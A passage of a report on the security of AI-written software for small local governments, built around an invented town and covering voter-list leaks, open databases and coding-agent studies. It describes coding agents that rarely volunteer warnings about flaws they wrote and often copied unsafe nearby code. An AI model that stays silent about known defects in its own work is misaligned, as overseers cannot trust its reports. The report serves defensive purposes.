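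Alberta had routinely given its voter list to parties, legislators and candidates for campaigning and fundraising. After a privacy breach involving one group's app, every party in the province lost that campaign tool. *Alberta changes voter list rules, eyes new legislation after privacy breach* (Farrell, 2026) reports that in September the province temporarily removed names, home addresses, phone numbers and voter identifiers from the parties' copies, leaving only the number of voters in each area. A November bill would tighten access further (The Canadian Press, *Alberta proposes new restrictions, penalties for provincial voter list after leak*, 2026).

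### What Georgia's unfixed ballot flaw has cost

Certification doesn't keep equipment free of flaws, and it can slow repairs. In October 2022, researchers disclosed a flaw in ballot scanners from Dominion Voting Systems, a company since sold and renamed Liberty Vote. The scanners shuffle their electronic ballot records so that nobody can tell who cast which ballot, but the shuffle can be reversed. The flaw threatens the secrecy of the ballot, which Georgia's constitution guarantees, but it doesn't let anyone change votes.

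Almost four years later, Max Springer of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) showed that the flaw was still exploitable in Georgia. Springer isn't a security researcher and used only public records and a $20 coding agent. CITP's *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot* (2026) reports that, within hours, Springer recovered the order in which voters had cast 1.52 million ballots in the May 2026 primary, or 98.9 percent of the in-person ballots in 114 counties.

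The order alone linked only about 1 percent of early in-person voters to their ballots with certainty. Springer then looked more closely at two places and matched most of the roughly 2,500 people who voted early there. *Georgia passed on election upgrades. A Princeton researcher exploited weakness in system* (Groves, 2026) reports that Springer identified more than 2,200 people "with fair certainty". There is no evidence that anyone else has used the flaw.

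Georgia bought the software in 2019, before today's AI coding tools existed, and hasn't updated it since, so AI-written code didn't cause this flaw. But AI later made it easier to exploit. Springer estimates that a trained programmer used to need weeks or months to write a working program that exploits a published flaw.

Georgia could have fixed the problem, as many other places with the same equipment did. Officials estimated that updating tens of thousands of touchscreens and thousands of scanners would cost $15 million. In 2023, they said it was impractical to do this before the 2024 presidential election. The legislature later funded neither the $15 million update nor a $66 million plan to remove QR codes from ballots, and in 2026 the secretary of state's office didn't ask for the money.

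In August 2026, a member of the State Election Board proposed a rule that would have required the update within weeks. Associated Press' *‘It’s really embarrassing that this is still a possibility’* (2026) reports that the board rejected the rule. A lawyer for the secretary of state's office had argued that the state hadn't certified the update, that installing it would take months and that nobody had funded it. Some board members also doubted that they had the authority to adopt the rule.

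Georgia officials have mostly treated the flaw as too convoluted to exploit. Gabriel Sterling of the secretary of state's office says that matching voters to ballots still involves guesswork, and that someone who wanted to buy votes would find it easier to use mail ballots. Revealing how a person voted is also a felony. These are fair points about the likely harm, but the argument that the flaw is too hard to exploit gets weaker as tools improve.

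The state's alternative to the update is to restrict and black out some of the records. Marilyn Marks, who directs an election transparency group, objects that insiders and vendors would still have the information. Georgia also released ballot-level data so that outsiders could verify its results, and withholding records would make that harder.

A small team could easily repeat Georgia's mistake on a smaller scale. The update already existed, and the hard part was mostly paying for it, approving it and finding time for it before an election. An AI agent makes software cheaper to write but helps much less with funding, approval and scheduling. Before Aldermere builds a system, it should know who will repair it in four years and who can order the repair.

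### Legislative systems

Small teams build bill trackers, hearing calendars, public comment forms, and searchable collections of local law. Most of the data is public, as with Govbot and the BetaNYC tools, so accuracy and availability usually matter more than confidentiality. A resident who reads the wrong hearing date may miss the chance to testify. If someone tampers with the text of a proposed ordinance on a town's website, residents may spend the meeting arguing about something the council never proposed.

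Comment forms and email alerts are the exceptions. An alert list stores little more than email addresses and the bills each person follows, but someone who follows every bill on asylum or abortion may not want their employer to know.

Residents of the City of Fairfax, Virginia, lost online access to meeting videos and agendas in October 2026. *Fairfax City meetings go offline, as FBI warns of AI-detected vulnerabilities* (Woolsey, 2026) reports that the city's vendor, Granicus, took the service down as a precaution after identifying a vulnerability in PHP, the programming language its platform uses. Government websites in Europe and elsewhere went offline because of the same flaw, according to Reuters' *Government websites go dark after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026). AI found the flaw, but it has not been shown that AI-written code caused it.

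Fairfax had to wait for its vendor. A town can at least post its agendas during an outage if it keeps copies that don't depend on the same software.

An attack on a website that only displays public documents can still do harm. MyBroadband's *State Capture website hacked* (2025) describes an attack on the site that held the documents and hearing transcripts of a South African inquiry into state corruption. The attackers replaced its pages with links to an Indonesian gambling operation and an online store. The article does not show that AI-written code was the cause. The attack put no secrets at risk because the documents were public, but readers could not use the site to consult them until its custodian restored it.

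That takeover was obvious to anyone who opened the page, and a news outlet raised the alarm. A change to one sentence in a transcript might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### Public-service systems

The broadest group includes event-planning tools like Burr Ridge's Eventide, booking pages, permit trackers, complaint forms and benefit eligibility checkers. These systems tend to hold more personal information than a bill tracker does. A failure might lose a family's application for heating assistance, or reveal to a landlord which tenant called the building inspector.

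The clearest documented case is CitySourced, a platform that local governments buy to handle residents' requests and complaints. *Over 42 million records exposed by local government technology platform* (Quinlan, 2026) reports that the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found an unencrypted database tied to the platform that anyone could open without a password. Fowler counted about 42 million documents and nearly 450,000 files, with records from 2016 to 2026. They included names, home addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, photographs from complaints and code violation reports, and logs of who had submitted them.

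The 42 million figure is the number of documents, not people. Fowler didn't report which towns and residents were affected or how long the exposure lasted, and Granicus, which acquired CitySourced in 2022, declined to say how many customers were involved. ExpressVPN, which published the report, sells privacy software and benefits from public worry about leaks. But Granicus didn't deny the exposure. It says it resolved the issue in August, immediately notified the customers involved and found no sign that any other party had accessed the data.

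Granicus didn't answer a question about what had made the database public, so we can't conclude that AI-written code was the cause. The company mentioned "revised permissions" in its statement, which suggests that somebody had set the access rules wrongly, a mistake people have made for decades without using AI.

### Whether AI-written code is worse than what towns already run

Public bodies already run a lot of insecure software, so a town might reasonably ask whether AI-written code would make things worse. allAfrica's *Wild Goats and Open Gates* (2026), an article by the South African news agency GroundUp, reports that government websites outside the state IT agency's network had more than 4,400 security flaws and that one server in five was vulnerable.

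Private firms don't set a high standard either. SC Magazine UK's *Vibe Coding Risks Are Real* cites research by the security vendor Checkmarx in which 75 percent of firms admitted that they sometimes or frequently deploy code they know is vulnerable. In Perry's experiment, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but comparisons overall have had mixed results. A town therefore can't assume that today's tools will do worse than a programmer.

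AI tools might eventually raise the standard of software security. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Security Leaders Can Safeguard Against Vibe Coding Security Risks* reports that the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged the industry to develop safeguards that would let well-trained AI tools write software that is secure by design. That is a goal for future tools, but a town has to choose among the ones it can use now.

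CitySourced supports part of the argument, because it shows that buying from a specialist doesn't guarantee security. The platform reportedly serves local governments in 38 US states, and a very basic failure still left their residents' details in an open database. A shared platform also means that one failure can expose people across many governments. Aldermere's form might hold the details of a few hundred speakers, so a leak from it would be much smaller.

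But CitySourced is only one case, and it made the news because it failed, so a town cannot use it to estimate how often purchased software fails. Even with such an estimate, the town could not fairly compare it with the 91 percent of vibe-coded applications in which Deng and colleagues found a flaw, because most flaws never lead to a known leak.

The ability to respond to a failure also matters. Granicus has a dedicated incident team, and it could tell its customers that it saw no sign of other visitors. If an outsider emailed Aldermere about an open database, the message might go unread until the analyst came back from vacation. Without good access records, the town couldn't tell whether anyone had copied the data in the meantime.

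The "no worse" argument also assumes that the AI-built tool replaces something equally risky. That may be true of Eventide, which replaced shared spreadsheets and email chains. But Aldermere's form would replace a paper sheet in the town hall that nobody can copy remotely, so it would add risk even if its code were as good as any vendor's. A town should compare a proposed tool with what it would otherwise use, which in many small places is paper, a phone call or a spreadsheet.

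### Three risk tiers

On October 26, 2026, Canada's national cybersecurity agency, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, published *Managing security risks in vibe coding*, a guide for organizations that use AI to write software. It recommends that they weigh the benefits against the risks before they start, and require more review, testing and approval as the risk rises. An authentication tool that handles secrets or personal information or supports critical infrastructure, for example, would need more oversight than a prototype or internal tool that uses no sensitive data.

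Most town projects fall somewhere between those two examples, and the advice doesn't specify where. A small team can apply it by asking four questions about each system it wants to build and using the answers to sort the systems into three tiers.

| Question | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What personal data does it hold? | None | Contact details that people give for one purpose | Sensitive details, or records on much of the population |
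| What could a failure do to people's rights? | Very little, because it repeats an official source that people can check | Cause a delay or inconvenience that staff can put right in time | Cost somebody a vote, a benefit, a home or their safety |
| Which records can it change? | None | Only its own | Official records |
| Who can reach it? | Staff, or the public for reading only | The public can submit information, and staff can log in to see it | The public can log in to see or change stored records |

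The highest answer, rather than the average, sets the tier, because a system that holds no personal data can still send people to the wrong polling place.

A Tier 1 project needs a second person to check the content and confirm that the four answers are true. A Tier 2 system needs someone who didn't build it to review and test it before launch, and a named manager to approve it in writing. For Tier 3, a small team should buy or reuse a system, pay for an independent professional review, or drop the project, rather than rely on its own review. It can still use an agent to make a prototype with invented data, which is a cheap way to find out what it needs from a vendor.

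The line between Tier 2 and Tier 3 is debatable. The Canadian guidance gives a tool that handles logins and personal information as its higher-risk example, and Aldermere's form has a staff login. It still makes more sense to keep simple forms in Tier 2 and use a login service the town already pays for, so that the agent doesn't have to write one. A rule that put every form like Aldermere's in Tier 3 would cover nearly everything a town might want to put online, and two busy people would probably ignore it.

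An agent can help answer the four questions, for example by listing what a planned system would store. But the Canadian guidance warns that AI tools tend to agree with their users, and recommends asking neutral questions. "What personal data would this hold, and where?" is better than "This is low risk, isn't it?"

### Aldermere's two tools and three harder cases

Aldermere's analyst had planned the polling-place lookup as a database with an administration page where staff could update locations. This version belongs in Tier 3 because a stranger who got into the page could send voters to the wrong building, and on election day the town might not find out in time.

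The IT generalist suggests a simpler page that searches a fixed file of streets and polling places copied from the county's official list. The page has no login and no way to edit the file from the web. The search runs in the visitor's browser, so the town never receives anyone's address. Each result links to the county's list and gives the election office's phone number. This version fits Tier 1 if the two employees check addresses from every precinct against the county's list before each election.

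An intruder could still take over the whole website, as happened to the South African inquiry. But Aldermere already has a website where an intruder could post false voting information, so the lookup adds little to that risk.

The sign-up form is in Tier 2 on all four questions. It holds contact details, changes only its own list and accepts entries from the public. If it fails on the night of a meeting, the clerk can take names at the door. A leak of the phone numbers would be harder to put right, so the form needs a proper review even though an outage would cause little inconvenience.

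Other projects are harder to place:

- *A bill tracker with email alerts.* The bills are public, so the tracker alone would be in Tier 1. Once it stores which residents follow which bills, it holds a rough record of their political interests. For a few general topics, such as roads or parks, Tier 2 is enough. A list of people who follow immigration bills belongs in Tier 3. The town could avoid the problem by publishing a feed that people follow with their own software, which needs no subscriber list.
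- *A form for reporting code violations.* It asks for the same contact details as the sign-up form, but it links a person to a complaint about a neighbor. A leak could lead to retaliation, so the form is in Tier 3. A version for potholes and broken streetlights that doesn't ask for names would drop to Tier 2.
- *A page that checks whether a household qualifies for help with its water bill.* It might store nothing at all. But if it wrongly tells a family that it doesn't qualify, the family may never apply, and nobody at the town hall would learn of the mistake. This possible loss of a benefit puts it in Tier 3. If the page only explains the published rules and invites everyone to apply, it can be in Tier 1.

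In each of these cases, the team can lower the tier by collecting less data or leaving a decision to a person. This usually costs less than extra security work and makes the program simpler to maintain.

A system's tier can also rise. The council might ask for a box on the sign-up form where speakers can say whether they need a sign-language interpreter or wheelchair access. The box would take a few minutes to add, but the form would then hold information about disabilities. Aldermere should ask the four questions again before changing what a system stores or who can use it.

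### Buying, reusing or not building

An agent makes building look nearly free, which can distort the comparison with other options. Burr Ridge's analyst spent a long weekend on Eventide, but that doesn't include years of repairs or the time someone else would need to understand the program after the analyst leaves. A vendor's price normally covers some of that work.

For Tier 3 systems, buying is usually the better choice, but the town still has to question vendors. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Recommended cyber security contract clauses for cloud services* (2024) provides model wording. The leaked CitySourced database held records going back ten years, so a town should ask when a vendor deletes old ones. The leak also suggests asking how quickly the vendor reports an exposure and whether the vendor can tell afterward who opened the data. A town of 20,000 people may not be able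 to change a large vendor's contract, but it can compare several vendors' answers.

Reuse is often the best option for information that another government already publishes. If Aldermere's county ran a good polling-place lookup, the town should link to it. In this invented example, the county publishes only a long PDF that is hard to read on a phone, so the town's page gives residents something easier to use. For simple forms, many office software packages include a form builder that can collect names without new code, though the town still has to set the permissions correctly. If a reused tool comes from a volunteer project, somebody should check that the volunteers still maintain it.

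A town can also decide not to build. Paper sign-up sheets are hard to steal in bulk, and they work during internet outages. But they exclude people who can't arrive early, and a clerk has to type up or read out the names. If the town refuses a useful project, the employee who asked for it may also build it anyway on a personal account, without the town's knowledge.

Aldermere's office software could collect the speakers' names, but the council also wants to sort them by agenda item and show the running order, which the software can't do. The town decides to build the form as a Tier 2 system. It will keep the paper sheet by the door so the clerk can switch the form off at any time without canceling public comment.

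## Setting up the project before any code is generated

Aldermere's analyst could have a first version of the sign-up form running within an hour. Several choices are much easier to make before starting. For example, turning off a vendor's right to train on the town's data takes a minute, but nobody can take back a list of residents' phone numbers that an employee has already pasted into a prompt.

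### The AI tool and the account

*AI Governance Card* (Abiola and Maffeo, 2026) sets out the Maryland state government's rules for what executive-branch agencies and their contractors must do before they use an AI coding assistant. The rules tie risk to how much a tool does by itself. Completing single lines carries little risk because the programmer reads every suggestion, while an agent that edits files and runs commands carries high risk because it may make unintended changes or leak data. Any assistant is also classed as high-risk if staff give it sensitive files, let it run commands without explicit approval, or leave on a setting that lets the vendor train on their data.

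| Status in Maryland | Tools | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Windsurf, GitHub Copilot, Google AI Studio | Government or enterprise versions only. Copilot users must opt out of training and turn on a filter against copied public code |
| Trial only | Cursor, Jules | Isolated test environments, with the chief information officer's approval |
| Restricted | Cline | Not for production use |
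| Prohibited | Free and individual versions of any tool | None |

Abiola and Maffeo add that state law prohibits assistants made by companies based outside the United States. Claude Code and Codex aren't on the list, so an agency would have to apply to the state's IT department to use either. The list dates from January 2026 and tools change quickly, so the conditions are more useful to a town than the product names.

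The ban on free and individual accounts is the easiest rule to copy, and many small governments need it. Vendors often train on what users type into these accounts unless they opt out, and more than a quarter of the officials in the Pennsylvania survey used free personal accounts for work. Aldermere should also open its code-hosting and web-hosting accounts in the town's name, with both employees as administrators. Otherwise the form could become unreachable when the analyst changes jobs.

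Maryland's later rules are harder to copy. Developers must fully understand AI-written code before they save it to the project, a colleague must review significant pieces, and someone must run penetration tests. These rules exclude vibe coding in the strict sense, so Aldermere would struggle to follow them, because its analyst can't explain every line of the form. Most of the setup rules, however, involve settings and habits that need no programming skill.

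### What the agent may see

Maryland bans personal information, health information and secrets from prompts. Developers use placeholders such as USER_SSN instead. This hardly limits the work, since an agent can add a phone number field without seeing anyone's phone number. People more often break such a rule by accident, for instance by pasting in an error message that contains a resident's record. An agent can also read the files in its project folder, so files containing personal information, such as a spreadsheet of last year's speakers, should be stored elsewhere.

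Maryland also allows only invented data for development and testing. Aldermere's analyst can ask the agent to make up 50 residents, including some with apostrophes in their names, some with no phone number and two who share a name. If their email addresses end in example.com, a domain reserved for such uses, test messages can't reach a real person.

Invented data would have kept real people's details from leaking in one of the projects that Deng and colleagues audited. The application saved backups of its database as files, which the user was supposed to keep out of the published code. The user didn't know this and published the backups on GitHub, exposing email addresses and scrambled passwords. Deng and colleagues traced 6.1 percent of all the flaws they found to security steps that the agent had left to the user.

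For the same reason, the town needs two copies of the form. The agent works only on the test copy, which has its own database of 50 invented residents. The live copy has a different database and different passwords, which the agent never receives. If the agent empties a table while trying to fix an error, only invented records are lost. Maryland requires isolated environments only for the tools it has on trial, but a team that can't judge an agent's commands should use one for every agent.

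### Where to keep secrets

The form needs at least two secrets, a database password and a key for the service that sends confirmation emails. The program should fetch them from the hosting service's protected settings when it starts. Writing them directly into the code is the quickest way to make a program work, but anyone who can read the code can then read the secrets too. For testing, the analyst can keep a separate set of low-value keys in a local file and tell Git, the program that records a project's history, to ignore that file.

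Disguising a secret does not make it safe to publish. In another project from the audit, the agent's instruction file included an instruction to protect an OpenAI key by shifting its characters along the alphabet, so that the key could "safely" go into the published code. The agent complied, although anyone can reverse such a shift.

The best-known figures on AI tools and leaked secrets come from GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), which covers 1.94 billion public commits (saved changes to a project) made on GitHub in 2025. Secrets appeared in 3.2 percent of commits that credited Claude Code as co-author, compared with 1.5 percent of all public commits. The higher rate is for Claude Code alone, so it shouldn't be quoted for AI tools in general.

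It is also out of date. The monthly rate peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August 2025 and had dropped to 13 by December, about the same as the rate for people. The yearly average of 3.2 percent is higher than the worst month's 3.1 percent, so GitGuardian presumably counted the two differently. For much of the year, Claude Code's commits were also about twice as long as people's, so they leaked roughly the same number of secrets per line. GitGuardian sells secret scanning and has an interest in alarming numbers, but its data suggest that a team using a current version of Claude Code is about as likely to leak a secret as anyone else.

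Keeping code private doesn't keep passwords and other secrets out of it, because people get careless when they think nobody is looking. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2 percent of organizations' internal projects, compared with 5.6 percent of public ones. Of the incidents it recorded inside organizations, 28 percent began entirely outside code, in chat messages, support tickets and shared documents. If the IT generalist emails the database password to the analyst, it will sit in two mailboxes even if the form's code contains no secrets.

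Official instructions can also mislead a beginner. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in published configuration files for MCP servers, the type of tool that BetaNYC makes. Setup guides for popular servers often tell users to put the key in that file. A volunteer who connects an assistant to legislative data could follow such a guide exactly and publish the key along with the project.

### Why a leaked secret needs replacing

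Deleting a secret from the code doesn't undo a leak. Git keeps every earlier version of a file, so the secret stays in the project's history, and other people may already have copied it. GitHub publishes a live feed of changes to public projects. Dylan Ayrey, who created a tool for finding secrets, told the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that criminals watch such feeds and are often quick to use the keys they find. Deleting a key ten minutes after publishing it may be too late.

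The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises American public bodies on these matters, had trouble with this itself. A contractor switched off GitHub's block on publishing secrets and had kept passwords and cloud keys in a public GitHub project since November 2025. CISA did not answer nine automated warnings, according to a July article by KrebsOnSecurity (2026). After KrebsOnSecurity alerted it in May, the agency took more than 48 hours to disable the most important keys and was still replacing others more than a week later. CISA says its logs show that nobody used the leaked credentials outside its own systems. Neither article mentions AI involvement.

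Many owners never replace leaked secrets. GitGuardian retested leaked secrets that had worked in 2022, and more than 64 percent of them still worked in January 2026. People put off replacing a key because it may be in use in several places, and changing it can break something. GitGuardian also examined data from 6,943 computers hit by one attack and found each working secret in about eight places on the same machine.

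A small team can replace secrets much more easily if it keeps a short list of what each one opens, which programs use it and how to issue a new one. If a secret leaks, the team should disable it at once, even if the form stops working for an hour, and then put a new one in the hosting settings. Cleaning up the old code can wait, because the old secret no longer opens anything.

### Whether agents repeat the flaws around them

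Agents usually read a project's existing code before they add to it, so that code affects what they write. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), a study from ETH Zurich, used two experiments to test whether agents also reproduce flaws in the existing code.

In the first, agents had to build a new web application in a project that already contained up to five finished ones. The agents wrote each of 24 applications, such as a form builder and an auction tracker, in four programming frameworks, for a total of 96 tasks. The new application didn't depend on the existing ones, and the request didn't mention them. Each agent did each task three times with no existing applications, three times with secure ones, and three times with ones that had flaws the new application could also have. A result counted as a success only if the application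 worked and withstood a set of automated attacks.

The experiment used three agents, running Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3. On average, flawed neighbors lowered their success rates by 3.4 percentage points, and secure neighbors raised them by 4.4 points. Secure neighbors helped GPT-5.6 Sol the most, raising its rate by 9.0 points.

The second experiment used five established open-source projects written in C or C++, including the video software FFmpeg. The researchers removed code where a programmer had once made a memory error, which lets a program read or write outside the memory set aside for it. Agents had to fill the gap from a short description. Each task had two versions, one where similar code elsewhere in the project was safe and one where it was unsafe. Each agent attempted both versions of all 20 tasks five times. An attempt succeeded if the project compiled and an input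 known to trigger the old error no longer crashed it.

The effect was much larger here. All five agents, now including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, did worse when the similar code was unsafe, by 25 to 49 percentage points, with an average gap of 35.4. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at the same task 91 percent of the time with safe code nearby and 42 percent of the time with unsafe code nearby.

The agents often identified their mistakes when asked but rarely volunteered a warning. When the researchers had each of three agents review flawed code it had just written, the agents identified the exact error in 69.9 percent of cases on average. When asked instead why they had written the code that way, the agents said in 76.5 percent of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project. Without being asked, Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the error in its closing message in 11.8 percent of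 flawed results, Claude Opus 5 in 5.9 percent, and the other three agents in none.

### Extending an old system or starting from a template

Suppose Aldermere has a permit lookup that a contractor wrote in 2013, and the analyst wants to add the sign-up form to it so residents have a single site. If the old program pastes visitors' text into its database commands, the agent may well build the form the same way.

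Neither of the study's averages quite fits this case. The web experiment covered the kinds of flaw a town is likely to have, but the agents could ignore the neighboring applications. In the C and C++ experiment, they had to work with the surrounding code, as they would in the permit lookup, but the flaws were memory errors, which rarely occur in the languages most town websites use. That experiment also had no neutral version, so part of the 35-point gap comes from the benefit of safe examples. The effect on an old municipal system is probably larger than a few points, but nobody has measured it.

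The type of flaw matters more than the general quality of the old code. In the web experiment, neighbors whose flaws couldn't occur in the new application made little difference. If Aldermere had to extend the permit lookup, it could start by repairing flaws that the agent might copy into the form, such as those in how the program accesses its database, and leave an outdated page layout for later. The analyst should also avoid asking the agent to match the existing style, a natural request that widened the gap for every agent in the C and C++ experiment, to 55 points for GPT-5.6 Sol.

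Building the form separately is simpler. The analyst can start with a template, a ready-made project that already includes the database connection, the forms and protections against common attacks. The results for secure neighbors suggest that an agent will imitate those protections to some extent. If the template is good, it makes sense to ask the agent to follow the existing style, since the same request increased the benefit of secure neighbors in the web experiment.

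The framework behind the template also matters. *BaxBench* (2025), an earlier test of AI-written web applications, found that the choice of framework significantly affected how often the applications worked and how secure they were. Neither study tested published templates, so the evidence for using them is indirect. A template also helps only while somebody maintains it, because its packages will need security fixes. Aldermere should prefer a template that the framework's own developers publish and have updated in the past few months.

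### Asking for secure code

Sun and colleagues also tested a one-sentence reminder: "Make sure to follow best practices for security and avoid common vulnerabilities." With no neighboring code in the project, it substantially raised all three agents' success rates on the web applications. Only working applications counted as successes, so this gain already accounts for any features the agents broke. In the C and C++ experiment, the reminder raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 42 to 68 percent with unsafe code nearby and from 91 to 100 percent with safe code nearby. The reminder therefore reduced the influence of unsafe examples but did not remove it.

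Warning agents not to copy bugs from existing code narrowed the gap for all five agents in the C and C++ experiment. But in the web experiment, the warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighboring code, compared with telling agents to follow the existing style. The agents apparently relied less on all the existing code, both secure and insecure.

The replay experiment by Deng and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Adding "ready for production" to a request more than halved the rate at which known flaws returned. For flaws that came from unstated security rules, the most common cause, the rate fell from 24.2 to 6.1 percent. The phrase didn't help when the request itself was unsafe. The researchers recorded whether the flaw came back, but not whether the feature still worked.

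Older models responded less reliably. In the BaxBench test, a general reminder considerably improved the output of three models that reason before they answer, but made no significant difference to the others. This may explain why people who tried such reminders a few years ago remember them as useless.

*Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reports that asking for "secure code" helps only sometimes, and that developers get better results by naming specific measures, such as adding random data to passwords before scrambling them. Detailed technical requests produced the most flaws in the replay experiment, but those requests described how to build the feature and left out the protection it needed. A beginner should therefore specify what must never happen, such as one resident seeing another's phone number, and let the agent choose the technique.

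Too much security advice can break features, as happened when Zhao and colleagues had an older agent predict likely flaws before starting each task. The agent listed about seven types of flaw per task, though most tasks had only one, and it still often missed the right one. When it was told the correct type, it broke fewer features, and the share that worked fell only from 57 to 55.4 percent.

*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Giving them reference material on relevant flaws made their code more secure on average but less likely to work. In one task, the code had to check a list of preferred languages like those web browsers send. With the extra material, four out of five attempts produced code that rejected valid lists. On a town website, that could lock out residents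 whose browsers list Spanish first. Aldermere should keep its instructions short and retest every feature after any security change.

### Written rules and enforced settings

Most coding agents read a file of standing instructions, such as Claude Code's CLAUDE.md, at the start of each session. An agent may not follow an instruction in this file, such as "never delete the live database", but a permission setting can block a command before it runs.

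Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, compared 870 security rules found in 481 public CLAUDE.md files with Claude Code's built-in controls. Only about 4 to 16 percent had a matching control, depending on how strictly a match is defined. A ban on running a particular command usually has one. The rule "Never commit secrets" needs a separate scanner, because the controls can check commands and file names but not whether a file contains a password. The percentages are approximate because an AI model did most of the sorting, with two security practitioners checking a sample, and the search missed about a third of the rules in the files.

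For a small team, this means using settings wherever they exist. Aldermere can block the agent from the folder that holds its test keys, as Maryland requires. It can then test the block by putting a made-up password in the folder and asking the agent to read it out. The strongest protection for the live database is still not giving the agent a password for it.

### Aldermere's setup list

The IT generalist and the analyst fill in one page together before the first prompt:

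1. The AI tool, code hosting and web hosting all run on business accounts in the town's name. Both employees are administrators, and training on the town's data is off.
2. The agent must ask before it runs commands. Nobody selects "always allow" for commands that delete, install or publish anything.
3. No residents' details or live passwords go into prompts or the project folder. Staff remove names and numbers from error messages before pasting them.
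4. The test copy and the live copy have separate databases and separate secrets. The agent can reach only the test copy.
5. The test database holds 50 invented residents with example.com addresses.
6. Live secrets stay in the hosting service's protected settings. GitHub's block on publishing secrets is on, and the agent has failed to read the made-up password.
7. The secrets register says what each secret opens, where the form uses it and how to replace it. It doesn't contain the secrets themselves.
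8. The form starts from a maintained template, separate from the 2013 permit lookup. The page records the template's name, version and last update.
9. The standing instructions are: "This will be a public website, so make it ready for production. Follow security best practices. Only logged-in clerks may see the speakers' contact details. If you leave a security step unfinished, stop and tell us."
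10. After each new feature, the analyst asks the agent to review its work for bugs, then tries the form again with the invented residents.

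## Restricting who can reach the data

Aldermere's sign-up form now works on the test copy. Submitting an invented resident's name and phone number brings up a thank-you message and nobody else's details, and the clerk's page lists all 50 speakers. This test covers only what the pages display, so the analyst still doesn't know what the database would return to a stranger who bypassed them.

### How an application can look finished while its data is open

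A web page runs on the visitor's device. On a traditional website, the page sends each request to a program on the owner's server, and that program checks the request before it fetches anything from the database. Many AI-built applications have no such program. Instead, the page directly contacts a hosted database service, such as Supabase. This saves a lot of work, but the database then needs its own rules about who may see which records.

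Supabase calls these rules *row-level security* because they apply to each row of a table, such as one speaker's entry. The right rules limit each visitor to the rows meant for that visitor. If a table has no rules, the database returns every row to anyone who has the application's public key, which every visitor's browser receives. This happens even if the page shows only one entry at a time.

Supabase intends its public key to be used in browsers, so its presence in a web page is not a leak. Supabase also issues a secret key that bypasses the row rules and belongs only on a server. A beginner who has learned never to put keys in a web page may worry about the public key and overlook the missing rules.

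An application can also be exposed when its maker thinks it is private but the platform that built it has published it at a public address. If the application has no login, anyone who finds the address can see what the staff see.

None of these mistakes produces an error message. Strict access rules cause errors during development, because pages fail to load until the rules let the right people in. An application with no rules works on the first attempt, so it looks more finished than a secure one.

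### The 2025 findings about Lovable

In March 2025, two employees of Replit, a competitor of Lovable, noticed that a Lovable-built site for turning LinkedIn profiles into websites let anyone read the email addresses of about 500 users. They then ran an automated check on 1,645 projects from Lovable's public showcase and found inadequate row-level access rules in 170 of them, or 10.3 percent (Palmer, 2025, *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*). The open tables held names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to other services.

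The check covered only home pages and didn't log in anywhere, so it probably missed some open tables. An automated check can also flag a table that its owner meant to be public, such as a price list. TechRadar later gave the result as 170 of "Lovable's 1,645 apps", but those were only the showcased apps, and nobody measured the rest. The audit by Deng and colleagues found access control failures in 64 percent of live applications, which is consistent with this result because the audit examined whole applications for every kind of access control failure.

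Palmer reported the problem to Lovable on March 21, 2025, and Lovable confirmed receipt three days later. In April, an engineer at another company independently found the same flaw and publicly described extracting home addresses and the amounts people owed. Ten days later, Lovable released a security scanner, but it checked only whether a table had an access rule, so a table with a rule letting everyone read everything would have passed.

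When the LinkedIn site was checked again in late May, it now seemed to restrict visitors who had logged in, but it placed no limits on those who hadn't. They could read the records and add new ones, and Palmer created an entry marked as paid without paying.

Palmer published the flaw as a CVE on May 29. The entry names Lovable because the same weakness kept recurring in what its customers built. The US government's entry, the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, is labeled "Disputed". *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and includes Lovable's objection that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data.

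Palmer worked for a rival and had a commercial reason to publicize the problem, but the independent discovery makes the finding hard to dismiss. Lovable's objection, which concerns who is to blame, has some basis because a customer can set the rules correctly. But many customers didn't know the rules existed, and the tool had built them a working application without any.

The answer makes little difference to what a town must do. A CVE in a packaged product usually leads to an update that fixes everyone's copy, but here each owner had to correct the rules in their own database. SentinelOne, a security company, advises organizations to do this regardless of Lovable's position.

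### Small databases attract thieves too

Researchers found most of the open databases described here, and they usually reported what they saw and deleted their copies, but a stranger found one in Singapore first. According to *Voluntary Undertaking by Stepup (Sup) Pte Ltd* (2026), a notice from the country's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), Stepup had not configured its row-level security properly, so anyone with the public key could view every table. In June 2025, somebody copied the names, email addresses and schools or colleges of about 607 people and posted them in the company's community channel on Discord, a chat service.

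The PDPC notice doesn't mention AI, so it doesn't show that AI-written code was the cause. The case still matters to Aldermere because the fault is the same one Palmer found, a regulator has confirmed the theft, and the database was only somewhat larger than a speakers' list would be in a year or two. Stepup fixed the problem by removing the public key and giving each role its own permissions.

### Moltbook's four repairs

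Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and comment, became briefly famous in January 2026. Its founder said publicly that AI had written all the code. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the cloud security company Wiz reports finding within minutes that the site's Supabase database had no rules limiting who could access which rows, so anyone could read and alter everything in it. The database held 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million tokens, each of which would have let a stranger take over an agent's account. It also exposed the agents' private messages, some of which contained keys to OpenAI accounts unconnected to Moltbook.

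This case comes close to the standard for "shown". The operator says that AI wrote the code, and Wiz confirmed the exposure and traced it to one database setting. Jameson O'Reilly, a researcher, found the same fault independently. It isn't known whether the AI tool ever suggested turning that setting on.

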